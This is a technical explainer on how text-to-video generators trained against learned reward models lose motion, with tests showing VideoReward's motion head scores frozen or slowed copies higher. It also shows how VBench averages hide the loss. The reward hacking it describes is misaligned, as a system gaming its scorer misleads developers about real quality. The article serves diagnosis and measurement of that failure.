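# Loss of motion in text-to-video generators optimised against learned reward models

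## How is a text-to-video generator trained against a learned reward?

A text-to-video generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a short clip. Developers usually train it in two stages. In pre-training, it learns from a very large collection of captioned video. In post-training, developers adjust it so that its clips come closer to what people want. One common form of post-training uses a second network, a reward model, which takes a prompt and a clip and returns a score meant to track how much a person would like the clip. Developers then update the generator so that its clips score higher.

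One way this training can fail is motion suppression, in which the score goes up while the clips move less. In bad cases, the clips are almost still. Some papers call this motion collapse. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses that name for the same failure in video editing, where a model alters an existing clip instead of making one from a prompt.

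### From noise to a clip

Most current generators work on a compressed version of video. In the standard design, an encoder compresses a clip in space and time into a smaller array of numbers (the latent), a transformer generates new latents, and a decoder turns them into pixels (Li, Gu and colleagues, *Video Generation Models*, 2026). The encoder in LongCat-Video, a 13.6-billion-parameter generator, shrinks video by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in each spatial direction (Meituan, *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, 2025).

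Flow matching trains the generator in the latent space. It takes the latent $x_0$ of a real clip, draws random noise $x_1$ of the same size, and mixes them as $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network takes $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt $c$ as input and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the clip to the noise. This prediction is called the velocity, $v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. To make a new clip, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and moves back in small steps, $x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t \, v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, until it reaches $t=0$. LongCat-Video takes 50 such steps for a 93-frame clip, before any speed-ups. Older diffusion models mix clip and noise on a different schedule and often predict the noise instead of the velocity, but Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, show that the sampling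 steps of both kinds take the same form, and the training methods below apply to both.

In this design, the generator produces all the frames together, and no setting fixes how much the clip moves. The amount of motion depends on the noise, the prompt and the weights, so any change to the weights can change it.

Most systems also use classifier-free guidance (CFG) when they sample. At each step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. In the sampling code that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, give, the guided velocity is

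$$v = v_{\text{uncond}} + s\,(v_{\text{cond}} - v_{\text{uncond}}).$$

At $s=1$ this is the ordinary prediction. A larger $s$ pushes the clip harder towards the prompt and also changes how much the clip moves, so the motion of two generators can be compared fairly only if both use the same $s$.

### Turning human choices into a score

Show people two clips for the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, assumes that each clip $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,c)$ and that the chance of a person picking clip A over clip B depends only on the gap between their scores:

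$$P(x_A \succ x_B \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_A,c) - r(x_B,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. To build a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text as input, and add an output that produces a score. They then train it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c))$ over many recorded choices, where $x_w$ is the clip that people picked and $x_l$ is the one they rejected. Adding ten to every clip's score leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on differences between scores.

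VideoReward, which Liu and colleagues built this way, is the most important video reward model for this subject. They used 12 text-to-video generators to make 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts, then arranged the clips into 182,000 pairs, each with clips from two different generators. For each pair, professional annotators chose the better clip or marked a tie, separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. The reward model has one output, or head, for each of these criteria. The visual-quality and motion-quality heads take only the video as input, while the text-alignment head also takes the prompt. The model receives clips at two frames per second.

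Because annotators often called a tie, Liu and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model with a third outcome. At their setting, the model gives two clips with equal scores a two-thirds chance of being judged a tie. On a benchmark of 26,500 new pairs, VideoReward matched people's overall preference 73.6% of the time with ties left out, and its motion-quality head matched their motion judgements 74.7% of the time. Both figures are well above chance, but the scorer and people still disagree on roughly one pair in four, and an optimiser will exploit those disagreements if they are all biased in the same direction.

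The model is called both VideoReward and VideoAlign. Its developers' leaderboard, *VideoGen-RewardBench*, lists it as VideoReward and links to a code repository called VideoAlign. Many later papers, including DanceGRPO, call the model itself VideoAlign.

VideoScore is older and learns from ratings instead of choices. For *VideoScore*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings from 1 (bad) to 4 (perfect) on five aspects of each clip: visual quality, temporal consistency, degree of dynamic change, text alignment and factual consistency. They trained an 8-billion-parameter multimodal model to predict the ratings, using 37,600 clips, including 4,000 real ones that got a 4 on every aspect. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with human ratings on the developers' own test set. On the newer generators in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, though, its overall accuracy was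 50.2%, no better than chance. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced a successor, *VideoScore2*, which writes out its reasoning along with its scores.

HPSv3 is a reward model for single images. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, trained it on 1.17 million pairwise choices between images, using a variant of the Bradley–Terry loss in which the network predicts a mean and a spread for each score, so that uncertain labels count for less. To score video, people apply it frame by frame, which Meituan does in two ways. One averages the score over all frames, with the fixed prompt "A high-quality image" in place of the caption. This average has no term for what happens between one frame and the next. The other uses the real caption and keeps only the best-scoring 30% of frames, so that a clip whose content changes over time is not penalised for frames that no longer match the caption.

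A VLM judge is a general vision-language model prompted to score a clip or choose between two, without any preference training. Li and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.8 for a quality score from 1 to 7 in their editing study. The instructions are easy to change, but the scores are coarse, so many clips get the same whole number. Early judges were also weak. The best one that He and colleagues tried in 2024, GPT-4o, reached an average correlation of only 0.23 with human marks, though it is now an old model and the figure should not be applied to current ones. A score written as text also gives no direct gradient, which rules out one of the training methods below.

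### What the training aims for

Raising the score without limit would let the generator drift anywhere. So the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the generator from before fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

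Here $\pi(x\mid c)$ is the probability that the generator produces clip $x$ for prompt $c$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(x\mid c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big).$$

Let $Z(c)$ be the constant that makes these probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(c) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$.

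The ideal trained generator can make the same clips as the reference, but it makes higher-scoring clips more often and lower-scoring ones less often. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises departure from the reference. A large $\beta$ leaves the generator almost unchanged, while a small one turns small differences in score into large differences in frequency, so nearly all the probability falls on the highest-scoring clips that the reference could have made. Real training only approximates this ideal, because it stops after a limited number of updates and a network can't represent every distribution.

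### Three ways of using the reward

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, comes from the training of language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted it to flow-matching image generators, and Xue and colleagues extended the approach to video at about the same time. One round of training starts with a prompt, for which the current generator makes a group of $G$ clips. The reward model scores them all. Each clip then gets an advantage, which compares it with its own group:

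$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update makes the denoising steps that produced above-average clips more likely and those that produced below-average clips less likely, with a cap on how far the probabilities can move at once. The full version also subtracts the KL penalty, which for these models is the squared distance between the current model's velocity and the reference model's, multiplied by a known factor.

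The ordinary flow-matching sampler is deterministic once it has its starting noise, so its steps have no useful probabilities to raise or lower. Training therefore uses a sampler that adds a little fresh noise at each step and corrects the velocity to keep the overall distribution at every noise level unchanged. Each step is then a draw from a Gaussian whose mean the network sets, and the trainer can compute how likely that draw was.

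Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the score differences within a group. If four clips score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, the same as for scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4. A small but consistent bias in the reward therefore affects the update as much as a large one when nothing else separates the clips. Meituan's developers divide by the largest standard deviation across all groups instead, because the differences in a group with little spread may reflect only errors in the reward model. If a VLM judge gives every clip in a group a 5, the group produces no update.

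Xue and colleagues applied GRPO to HunyuanVideo, an open text-to-video generator, with VideoReward's visual and motion heads as the reward. The motion-quality score, which the training maximised, rose from 1.37 to 3.85, but it doesn't measure how much the clips moved. They also dropped the KL penalty by default because they saw little difference without it. In the Flow-GRPO experiments on images, however, Liu and colleagues found that dropping it made the outputs for a prompt collapse towards one another. Without the penalty, the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer describes what training converges towards, and only the length of the run and the size of the updates limit how far the generator moves from its starting point.

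A method closely related to GRPO, introduced in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), avoids the noisy steps. It scores finished clips, mixes each one with noise as in pre-training, and pulls the network's predicted velocity towards well-scored clips and away from poorly scored ones. A second term keeps the velocity close to an anchor, such as the frozen reference.

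Back-propagation works differently. GRPO needs only the number that the reward model returns. But a reward model is itself a neural network, so a trainer can also compute how the score would change with each pixel, and pass that signal back through the decoder and into the generator's weights. Running it through all 50 sampling steps would take an enormous amount of memory. ReFL (reward feedback learning) therefore stops at a randomly chosen late step, jumps from there to an estimate of the finished picture, and back-propagates through that one jump. DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning) runs the sampler to the end and keeps the gradient for only the last few steps. In its one-step version, DRaFT-1, the last step is $x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, and the update follows

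$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c) = -\,t\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0} r(x_0,c).$$

The reward gradient carries much more detail than a single number per clip, so it tends to raise the score in fewer updates. It also fits the generator more directly to the reward model's quirks. The basic form of DRaFT has no KL penalty. Memory remains the practical obstacle for video. According to Liu and colleagues, a VLM-sized reward model and a large video decoder together do not fit on current GPU setups without special workarounds.

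Direct preference optimisation (DPO) never computes a score during the training itself. It starts from pairs with a known winner $x_w$ and loser $x_l$. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives $r(x,c) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the awkward $Z(c)$ cancels, which leaves a loss in terms of the generator alone:

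$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right).$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for flow-matching models, so the loss uses the network's prediction errors instead. It falls when the network predicts the winner's velocity better than the reference does and the loser's velocity worse. The labels can come from people, but a scorer often supplies them because it is cheaper. Before running DPO, Liu and colleagues replaced the human labels in their training set with labels from VideoReward, averaging its three heads. Any bias in the scorer then enters training through the labels.

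### When the score and the goal come apart

Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises without the improvement it is meant to measure, or at the expense of something people care about. Liu and colleagues found a clear case with DPO. Deriving the loss directly for flow models makes $\beta$ shrink towards zero at high noise levels, which weakens the constraint that keeps the generator close to the reference model there. After training with this loss, the generator scored higher than before on VideoReward's visual quality for 88% of prompts in one test set and on motion quality for 91%, but on text alignment for only 28%, where 50% would mean no change. Holding $\beta$ constant raised the text-alignment figure to 68%. Without a text-alignment head, VideoReward's scores would have shown only the improvements.

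The same problem can affect motion, and the formula for $\pi^*$ shows roughly how much. Suppose that for some prompt the reference model makes a nearly still clip one time in ten, and that the scorer gives such clips 0.5 more than the rest, which all score alike. The ideal trained generator then makes still clips about 15% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and about 94% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The KL penalty does not specifically protect motion, because it penalises any departure from the reference at the same rate.

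These numbers are invented, but Meituan did see a pull towards static video when HPSv3 was the only reward, and Choi and colleagues report that preference and visual-quality rewards can favour nearly static clips. Developers mostly see the reward curve during training, so they can mistake a loss of motion for improvement unless they also measure motion separately. One such measure is Dynamic Degree, the share of clips whose measured movement passes a threshold.

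## How is the amount of motion in a generated clip measured?

Most measures of motion start from optical flow, an estimate of how far the content at each pixel moves between one frame and the next. Each pixel has a horizontal shift $u$ and a vertical shift $v$, and the distance moved is $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ pixels. If a ball moves 20 pixels to the right in front of a still wall, the flow is (20, 0) on the ball and (0, 0) on the wall.

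Software has to infer the flow, because a video file holds only colours. The classic assumption is that a point keeps its brightness $I$ as it moves, so that $I(x+u,\,y+v,\,t+1) \approx I(x,y,t)$. This is one equation with two unknowns, $u$ and $v$, and on a plain white wall many different shifts satisfy it equally well. RAFT, the neural network that most work on generated video uses to estimate flow, compares learned features of every pixel in one frame with those of every pixel in the next, then refines its estimate over repeated small steps. The result is apparent movement, so a camera panning across an empty room produces a lot of it.

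### From flow to Dynamic Degree

VBench is the most common benchmark for text-to-video generators. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, split video quality into 16 dimensions, each with its own automatic score. They added Dynamic Degree because some generators made static clips even when the prompt described movement, and gained an unfair advantage on other dimensions by doing so. The supplement to the conference version, *VBench* (2024), describes the procedure:

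1. Generate clips for a fixed set of prompts.
2. Run RAFT on consecutive frames of each clip.
3. Average the largest 5% of the flow lengths.
4. Compare this average with a threshold and label the clip as moving or static.
5. Report the percentage of clips labelled as moving.

The 5% rule keeps the motion of small objects from being averaged away. If an object covers 5% of the frame and moves 20 pixels while the rest stands still, the mean over the whole frame is 1 pixel, but the mean over the 5% of pixels that move most is 20. The rule still understates the motion of very small objects. An object that covers 1% of the frame and moves 30 pixels gives a mean of only 6, because four-fifths of the selected pixels belong to the still background.

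The written description doesn't give a value for the threshold. Choi and colleagues use the same top-5% average in their own reward, with a threshold of $6\min(H,W)/256$ pixels for a frame of height $H$ and width $W$, or 11.25 pixels at a resolution of 480 × 832. They compare frames a fifteenth of a second apart, so an object has to cross about a fifth of the frame's width every second to reach the threshold. Gentle motion, such as a person breathing or leaves stirring, stays well below it.

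### Measures that a frozen clip passes

Several other VBench dimensions have names that suggest motion, but a frozen clip gets a perfect or nearly perfect score on all of them. Subject consistency uses DINO, an image network whose features are sensitive to the identity of an object. It compares each frame's feature vector $d_t$ with those of the first frame and the previous frame:

$$S_{\text{subject}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle d_1, d_t\rangle + \langle d_{t-1}, d_t\rangle\big).$$

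The vectors have unit length, so if all $T$ frames are identical, every product is 1 and so is the score. Background consistency uses the same formula with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The flicker score takes the average difference in pixel value between neighbouring frames and subtracts it from the maximum, so it is also perfect when nothing changes.

A frozen clip scores well on VBench's motion smoothness metric, even though the name suggests a measure of movement. The metric drops every second frame, uses an interpolation network to reconstruct the missing frames, and compares the results with the originals. Jerky motion is hard to interpolate, while a frozen clip is trivial. Warping error, a common measure outside VBench, also favours frozen clips. It uses optical flow to shift the pixels of one frame to where they should be in the next, then measures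 the remaining difference, which is zero if nothing moves.

These measures help find flicker, jerks and objects that change shape, but they assess how good the motion is, not how much of it there is. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Analytic Score Optimization for Multi Dimension Video Quality Assessment*, rate the two separately in a dataset of about 40,000 clips, mostly ordinary user-made video with some AI-generated material. At least three trained annotators rated each clip from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on five dimensions, including Motion Quality (smoothness and stability) and Motion Amplitude (the degree and extent of movement). A shot of a mountain from a fixed camera can have high quality and low amplitude, and a shaky phone video of a football match can have the reverse. VideoReward has a single motion-quality head and no separate score for amplitude.

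More movement does not always make a clip better. In *V.I.P.*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) compressed video generators by removing parts of the network and retraining what was left. Some of the cut-down models had very high dynamics scores but poor consistency, and the high dynamics scores offset the poor consistency in the total. They then also required a high consistency score when choosing which parts to remove.

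### What Dynamic Degree leaves out

Dynamic Degree gives each clip only a yes or a no, so it doesn't depend on how far a clip is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 11.25 pixels and training cuts every clip's top-5% average from 40 pixels to 12. Dynamic Degree stays at 100, though 70% of the motion has gone. If the average had instead dropped from 12 to 11, Dynamic Degree would have fallen from 100 to 0. The measure is good at detecting clips that become nearly still, but poor at showing how much a generator has slowed when its clips had a lot of motion to begin with.

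Dynamic Degree also counts camera movement. A pan or a shake displaces almost every pixel, so a clip can count as dynamic even if the people in it don't move. This matters particularly for trained generators, since *Stream4D* (Ban, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards that freeze the scene and leave only the camera free to move. Subtracting the frame's median flow partly fixes the problem by removing most of a uniform pan. Choi and colleagues do this in one version of their reward, but the standard Dynamic Degree does not.

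The choice of prompts also affects the score. VBench computes Dynamic Degree on prompts that Huang and colleagues wrote for subject consistency, and they describe each prompt as having a movable subject in a non-static action. But Kim and colleagues found that many of the prompts naturally call for little or no motion, so a generator loses points for following them correctly. They therefore relabelled each prompt as static or dynamic and credited a still clip when the prompt was static.

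How they did the relabelling is less clear. Their main text describes it as manual, but their supplement describes labels from a language-model instruction that rates the motion in a prompt from 1 to 3. Only a 3 counts as dynamic. A 2 means minimal motion, so a completely frozen clip gets full credit on prompts that ask for a little movement, which seems too generous for measuring loss of motion. A generator that freezes everything would score zero on the original Dynamic Degree, but on the relabelled version it would get a point for every prompt in the static group. The relabelled score is therefore less useful for detecting motion suppression, though it better tests whether a generator follows its prompts.

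The choice of prompts has a large effect on measured motion. In the VBench supplement, the generator LaVie has a Dynamic Degree of 49.72 on the subject-consistency prompts and 6.51 on the background-consistency prompts, which mostly describe places.

### How many clips stand behind a number

Many published values of Dynamic Degree are multiples of 1/72. For instance, Choi and colleagues report 54.17 for an untrained generator, which is 39 clips out of 72. They made one clip per prompt, so each clip changes the score by 1.39 points. In the original VBench supplement, the values for the subject-consistency prompts are multiples of 1/360 (49.72 is 179 out of 360), which fits 72 prompts with five clips each.

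A share $p$ measured on $n$ independent clips has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 39 out of 72 clips, that is 5.9 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 43% to 66%. With 360 clips, five per prompt, the interval would shrink to about 5 points either side. In practice it would be somewhat wider, because clips made from the same prompt tend to be similar.

Comparing two generators on the same prompts is more precise than this suggests, because some of the variation between prompts cancels. The precision depends on how many clips switch between moving and still. If ten clips stop moving after training and four others start, the score falls by 8.3 points with a standard error of about 5, so even that drop could be chance. The generators' percentage scores alone don't show how many clips switched in each direction.

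By this standard, some reported differences are too small to distinguish from sampling error. *Growing with the Generator* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained Wan2.1-1.3B, an open text-to-video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, and lists Dynamic Degree among the improvements. The score rose from 56.94 to 58.33, a difference of one clip. In one of Choi and colleagues' training runs, it fell from 54.17 to 2.78, a difference of 37 clips, which sampling error can't plausibly explain.

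Comparing papers is also difficult because their baseline scores differ. For the same untrained Wan2.1-1.3B, Li, Liang and colleagues report a Dynamic Degree of 56.94, while Choi and colleagues report 54.17 without classifier-free guidance (CFG) and 65.28 with it. Both groups used 53-frame clips at 480 × 832, but Choi and colleagues used expanded rewrites of the VBench prompts and sampled differently. They also found that CFG lowered Dynamic Degree from 64.63 to 47.97 on SkyReels, a generator that animates a given image, so guidance does not always raise the score.

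It is safest to compare a trained generator with its own starting point, using results from the same paper with the same prompts, sampler and guidance. For example, the main results table in Choi and colleagues lists 58.33 for a version of Wan2.1-1.3B trained with DanceGRPO, a value copied from earlier work that used CFG. That is about seven points below their own guided baseline of 65.28. Li, Liang and colleagues list the same 58.33 alongside 56.94 for the untrained model, which makes it a gain of one clip. Choi and colleagues state that the copied results follow a different protocol, but a reader who skims the column will mistake the gain for a loss.

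### How an average hides the loss

VBench also combines its dimensions into summary scores. Seven of them, including Dynamic Degree, make up Quality, and the other nine make up Semantic, which concerns agreement with the prompt. The Total is 80% Quality and 20% Semantic. For Quality, VBench first stretches four of the temporal scores, which otherwise all sit near 100, over a wider range. It then averages the seven dimensions with half weight for Dynamic Degree:

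$$\text{Quality} = \frac{\text{sum of the six other dimensions} + 0.5 \times \text{Dynamic Degree}}{6.5}.$$

This recipe reproduces the Quality scores of five of the six models in Li, Liang and colleagues' main table to within 0.01 points. The sixth is off by about 0.8 points, which one misprinted digit in its aesthetic score would explain. Dynamic Degree therefore has 7.7% of the weight in Quality and 6.2% in the Total.

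The next table gives the recipe's results for the untrained Wan2.1-1.3B and for a hypothetical version whose clips are all frozen but whose individual frames look just as good.

| Dimension | Published score | Range stretched to 0–100 | After stretching | If every clip were frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 95.19 | 14.62–100 | 94.4 | 100 |
| Background consistency | 96.80 | 26.15–100 | 95.7 | 100 |
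| Temporal flickering | 99.38 | 62.93–100 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Motion smoothness | 98.32 | 70.6–99.75 | 95.1 | 100 |
| Dynamic Degree (half weight) | 56.94 | none | 56.9 | 0 |
| Aesthetic quality | 60.92 | none | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Imaging quality | 67.65 | none | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| **Quality** | **83.15** | | | **81.3** |

Losing all motion lowers Quality by 4.4 points through Dynamic Degree but raises it by 2.5 points through the four consistency and smoothness dimensions. The net loss is 1.8 points of Quality, or about 1.5 points of the Total if the Semantic score stays the same. Semantic would probably drop a little, since one of its nine dimensions checks whether people perform the right action.

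An increase of six points each in aesthetic and imaging quality would offset the whole loss, and an image-based reward pushes up both. The Total can therefore rise while a generator's clips become almost motionless. In one of Choi and colleagues' runs, it rose from 76.02 to 80.39 with a Dynamic Degree of 5.56. Huang and colleagues warned against reducing video quality to a single number, and a paper that reports only the Total gives almost no information about motion suppression.

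### Asking a judge about motion

Another approach is to show a vision-language model two clips and ask how the motion changed. Ban and colleagues did this in *Stream4D*, a method for training generators that produce video in successive chunks. Their judge, Gemini-3.5-Flash, receives the text prompt, a clip from the base model and one from the trained model. The second clip isn't labelled with the method that produced it.

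One question covers only the amount of motion. The judge gives 1 point if the trained model preserved the motion of the base clip, ½ if it reduced it and 0 if it mostly lost it. The instructions define motion as real movement of subjects and objects. They exclude camera pans over a frozen scene and flickering texture, both of which optical flow has trouble with.

A second question combines motion with consistency. The trained clip wins only if it keeps roughly as much motion as the base clip and its moving objects hold their shape and identity better. A frozen clip always loses. Under the instructions, a video that "looks cleaner only because it stopped moving" counts as worse. Ban and colleagues ask each question twice, with the clips in opposite orders, and average the answers to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

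Two of their test runs on one base model show why they need both questions. The run without the reward term for consistent geometry kept nearly all its motion (0.98 out of 1) but won only 24% of the combined comparisons, because its objects did not hold their shape. The run without the motion term had the best geometric consistency of the variants in that test, but its motion score was 0.34 and it won only 31% of the comparisons.

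The judge's results are repeatable. When Ban and colleagues ran it again on two of their trained models, the motion score changed by at most 0.005 and the win rate by at most 1.2 points. Repeatable results can still be wrong, and in a small comparison on 50 prompts the judge rated Stream4D's motion more favourably than human raters did. The scores are also relative to a particular base model, so a trained generator can get the top score for preserving the motion of a base model whose clips hardly moved.

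Because Ban and colleagues chose the rule about frozen clips in advance, a low combined win rate for a generator that produces still clips can show that it stopped producing motion, but not that viewers would have minded.

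## Do reward models and VLM judges score clips higher when they move less?

Several reward models and VLM judges give higher scores to clips with less motion, but the strength of this preference depends on both the scorer and the clips. The most detailed test used edited videos, not text-to-video output.

The suspicion that they do predates most current reward models. In *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models*, Liao, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced DEVIL, a benchmark with about 800 prompts that range from static scenes to very fast action. They generated clips with systems such as Gen-2 and Pika, and gave each clip a dynamics score that combines optical flow with other measures of change over time. Clips with higher dynamics scores got lower marks for subject consistency, background consistency and motion smoothness, as expected from how VBench computes those marks. They also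 got lower marks for naturalness from a VLM judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which sorted clips into five levels from "Almost Real" to "Completely Fictitious". Liao and colleagues concluded that a generator could "cheat" to get high quality scores by making clips that hardly move.

These correlations compare different clips, so they can't show that a scorer is biased against motion. Generators make more mistakes when a lot is moving (Liao and colleagues give the example of a cat with an extra leg), and an unbiased scorer should mark clips down for those mistakes. Separating the two explanations requires pairs of clips that show the same thing and differ only in how they move.

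### The motion ladder

Li, Gao and colleagues built such pairs in their November 2026 study of video editing. They took 120 edited clips from VE-Bench, a set of human-rated edits, with 15 clips from each of eight editing models. They made three copies of each clip, all the same length as the original. Hold-2 shows every second frame twice, Hold-4 shows every fourth frame four times, and the frozen copy repeats the first frame throughout. The original and its three copies form one motion ladder, and the capture rate is the share of ladders in which one of the copies scores highest.

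VideoReward's motion-quality head had a capture rate of 98%. For each of the eight editing models, whether its clips moved a lot or a little, the head gave a copy the top score in at least 14 of the 15 ladders. Liu and colleagues intended the opposite. With each clip, they instruct VideoReward to give a low motion-quality score if the video is largely static. The capture rate was only 22% for the text-alignment head, 76% for VideoReward's overall score and 80% for VideoScore.

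VideoReward's 76% and VideoScore's 80% are about what guessing would produce. Three of the four clips in a ladder are copies, so a scorer that picked one at random would choose a copy 75% of the time. With 120 ladders, a rough 95% interval runs from 68% to 84% for VideoReward and from 73% to 87% for VideoScore, and both include 75%. The 98% and the 22% are far outside what chance would produce.

A capture rate near 75% doesn't prove indifference either. A scorer could like one copy more than the original and another copy less, and the two could cancel. Comparing the original with one copy at a time avoids this problem, and here guessing gives 50%. Li, Gao and colleagues report these rates for hold-2, for the frozen copy and for three further copies:

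- Flow attenuation slows the clip to a fifth of its speed and fills the gaps by blending neighbouring frames, so the motion is slow but doesn't stutter.
- Segment freeze holds the middle 40% of the clip still.
- Burst freeze inserts four short freezes of three frames each, at random positions.

The table gives the share of clips for which each scorer rated the original above the copy. With 120 clips, sampling error is about 9 percentage points either way for shares near 50%.

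| Copy | VideoScore | VideoReward, overall | VideoReward, motion-quality head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-2 | 58% | 35% | 11% |
| Frozen | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Flow attenuation | 74% | 40% | 11% |
| Segment freeze | 40% | 57% | 57% |
| Burst freeze | 48% | 53% | 69% |

VideoScore's ratings barely change with the amount of motion. Its average scores for the original and the ladder's three copies differed by less than 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. It tended to rate the slowed copy below the original, perhaps because blended frames look ghostly, and rated the copy with a frozen middle slightly higher. A reward that is insensitive to motion does not by itself push a generator towards stillness, but it also does not penalise a loss of motion that has another cause.

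VideoReward's overall score has a real but moderate bias towards hold-2 and the slowed copy. Its 43% against the frozen copy is within sampling error of 50%.

The motion-quality head is strongly biased towards clips with less motion, even when they don't stop completely. It scored the smoothly slowed copy above the original 89% of the time, so the stutter in the hold copies can't fully explain the bias. It did not score the partially frozen copies higher, and it scored the original above the burst-freeze copy 69% of the time. The head seems to give lower scores when motion stops and starts abruptly, but higher scores when the whole clip slows down or freezes.

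People who compared originals with hold-2 and hold-4 copies nearly always preferred the originals. Li, Gao and colleagues also tested a hand-built reward on the same ladders. Its capture rate was 97%, largely because of a term for similarity between frames.

### Two heads that cancel out

When Li, Gao and colleagues froze clips, VideoReward's average overall score barely changed, from −1.54 to −1.51, but the scores from two of its heads moved in opposite directions. The average motion-quality score rose from −0.65 to −0.13, and the average text-alignment score fell from −0.17 to −0.76. If the overall score is the sum of the three heads' scores, the average visual-quality score must have risen by about 0.10.

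So the overall score barely changes when a clip is frozen, but only because a gain of about half a point and a slightly larger loss nearly cancel. Changing the weights of the heads changes that balance. For example, Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on the visual and motion heads alone, without the head that gave frozen clips lower scores in this test. The scores come from edited clips, where the text is an editing instruction, so they don't show how large the same effects would be on HunyuanVideo's output.

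### What the hold copies remove

Hold-2 is the mildest copy on the ladder, and it does not reduce how far things move. If a ball moves 5 pixels per frame in the original, it moves 0 pixels, then 10, then 0, then 10 in the hold-2 copy, so the average is still 5. The copy has half as many distinct frames and more stutter, but the ball ends up in about the same place as in the original. Hold-4 works the same way with longer pauses. Only the frozen and slowed copies greatly reduce total movement across the clip, so they are closer to motion suppression in a trained generator.

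The motion-quality head's result for hold-2 is also somewhat puzzling. At VideoReward's usual rate of two frames per second, hold-2 can only replace a sampled frame with the one just before it, which is nearly identical. Yet the average score rose from −0.65 to −0.33, and stayed at −0.33 for hold-4. A side effect of making the copies seems unlikely to explain the rise, because Li, Gao and colleagues kept the length and encoding the same, and such an effect should also have raised the scores of the partly frozen copies, which the head didn't favour. The result would be less strange if they sampled frames more densely than usual. Either way, the frozen and slowed copies are better evidence about this head.

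All of these copies are artificial because they reuse the frames of an existing clip, while a generator that has learned to make slower clips produces new frames with their own lighting, detail and mistakes. The ladder can show how a scorer's ratings change when one thing is altered and everything else is fixed, but not how often a generator would learn to make that change during training.

### Why comparing different clips can mislead

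The motion-quality head rated the hold-2 copy above its original 89% of the time. Across the 120 original edits, however, the head's score had a correlation of +0.15 with the amount of motion, which taken alone suggests that it scores clips slightly higher when they move more.

Both can be true because the correlation compares different clips, while the ladder compares versions of one clip. Suppose a clip of a runner scores −0.5, a clip of a parked car scores −0.8, and the hold-2 copy of each scores 0.3 higher than its original. The runner moves more than the car and scores higher, so motion and score are positively correlated across the originals, even though both hold-2 copies score higher. (The scores are invented, but 0.3 is about the average gain that the head gave to hold-2.) The score also depends on what a clip shows and how well the model made it, which can easily hide a preference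 for less motion when different clips are compared.

The correlation is also weak. With 120 clips, its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.32, so it might well be zero.

The comparison within a clip matters more for training, because GRPO only compares clips made for the same prompt. Given the runner prompt, it compares several clips of the runner, and a head that scores the slower ones higher will push the generator toward slower motion. This is still not quite the same as the ladder comparison, because each clip in the group has its own artefacts.

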